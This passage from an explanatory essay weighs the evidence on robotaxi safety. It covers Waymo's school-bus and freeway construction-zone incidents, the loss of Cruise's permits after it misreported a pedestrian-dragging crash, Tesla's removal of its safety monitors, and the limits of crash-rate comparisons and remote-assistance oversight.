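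One of the later incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how, on 12 January, an empty Waymo stopped correctly for a bus in Austin, then asked a remote assistant, a person who advises the car from a distance, whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop signs were still out. The car was suitably cautious in consulting a human, and an update to the driving software alone would not prevent the assistant's mistake. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so Waymo's claim to do better than people is plausible, but the company doesn't appear to have published the data behind it.

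### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo began public freeway rides in November 2025, after the period covered by the 56.7-million-mile study. It paused them in May 2026 because its cars were entering construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. Freeway rides resumed in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

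In the autumn, three Waymos drove into a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the DMV called the company's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from California freeways. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every other market.

The company said that the construction-zone encounters on Route 101 had caused no collisions or injuries. The DMV's rules don't require either for an imminent hazard, which they define as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if cars keep operating while the department investigates. This is a sensible trigger for rollback, since a rule that required crashes would let construction workers be hurt first. The encounters also show that a good record on one kind of road is weak evidence of safety on another. Construction closures are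 rare in any one place, so a company could drive the 25,000 test miles now required for a new type of road without meeting many of them.

### How Cruise lost its permits

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

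Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said that Cruise had shown them video only up to the first stop, and that the department had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise disputed this at the time. Lawyers hired by Cruise to investigate concluded that its staff had tried to play the full video for regulators but had connection problems, and that they had not mentioned the dragging. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and for testing without a driver, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented safety information. In 2024, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to federal investigators, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis.

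In a table of crash rates, this would count as one injury crash started by a human driver. The most dangerous mistake came after the impact, and regulators could learn of it only from the company's full account. Researchers who compare crash rates also depend on the companies, because they take their data from federal reports that the companies write.

California can now suspend a permit immediately if a company misrepresents safety information, and can demand video and sensor data after a crash. Cars must also store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before any collision. That minimum would not have covered the dragging, because it happened after the collision.

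### Tesla's removal of its monitors

Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat to watch the car. In January 2026, it began offering rides in some of the cars without an employee on board. Texas had no equivalent of California's stages at the time, so Tesla could choose when to remove the employee without first meeting a public mileage requirement.

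Tesla has published much less evidence than Waymo to support removing its safety monitors. Its safety reports mostly cover private cars whose owners supervise the software, and a low crash rate with an attentive owner is weak evidence that a car is safe with nobody watching. At least up to early 2026, Tesla kept the crash descriptions in its federal reports confidential. It doesn't appear to have published a comparison of its unsupervised taxis with human drivers on the same roads. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the monitors had been preventing crashes.

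Raw crash counts don't measure risk per mile. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* points out that Tesla accounts for most federal reports about driver-assistance systems, but this reflects the size of its fleet more than a higher risk per mile. The Los Angeles Times reported in November 2026 that NHTSA had opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab, a purpose-built robotaxi, one day after its launch in Austin.

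### Objections to Waymo's record

Waymo employees wrote the main comparisons and chose the benchmark and the corrections. But the crash reports and the method are public, so other researchers can repeat the work. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types among driverless and human crashes, which doesn't require Waymo's mileage. Intersection and single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of the driverless crashes, which fits Waymo's results, but this method can't show whether driverless cars have fewer crashes per mile overall. California's new quarterly mileage reports should make it easier to check that rate independently.

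Another objection is that Waymo drives on easier roads. Matching by place, vehicle and road type corrects for much of this, but conditions can still differ within a city. If Waymo stops service in bad weather while people keep driving, its cars avoid some of the most dangerous miles. The comparison also can't be extended to places or road types missing from the data, as the freeway incidents showed.

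The regular reports don't include how often driverless cars ask remote assistants for help or how often the assistants' answers are wrong. The DMV calls the assistants' role critical, and its rules require them to hold a driving licence and to have training for each kind of request they answer. State Senator Dave Cortese told CBS News, in *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*, that the nearest human to a driverless car is its remote operator. He has proposed a limit on how many vehicles each operator may monitor.

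Waymo can fairly argue that its crash rate should reflect the assistants' help, because that help is part of the service passengers use. But the rate then applies only to the level of help that produced it. If the company doubled the number of cars per assistant, each car might wait longer for an answer or get a more rushed one, and the miles already driven would be weaker evidence of how safe the cars were. The regular reports would not reveal the change until cars began to stall or crash, and they would omit incidents like the one in Austin, in which the car did neither. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law, and Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) says the company must respond within 72 hours. These notices provide evidence from outside the company, but only of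 violations that an officer sees.
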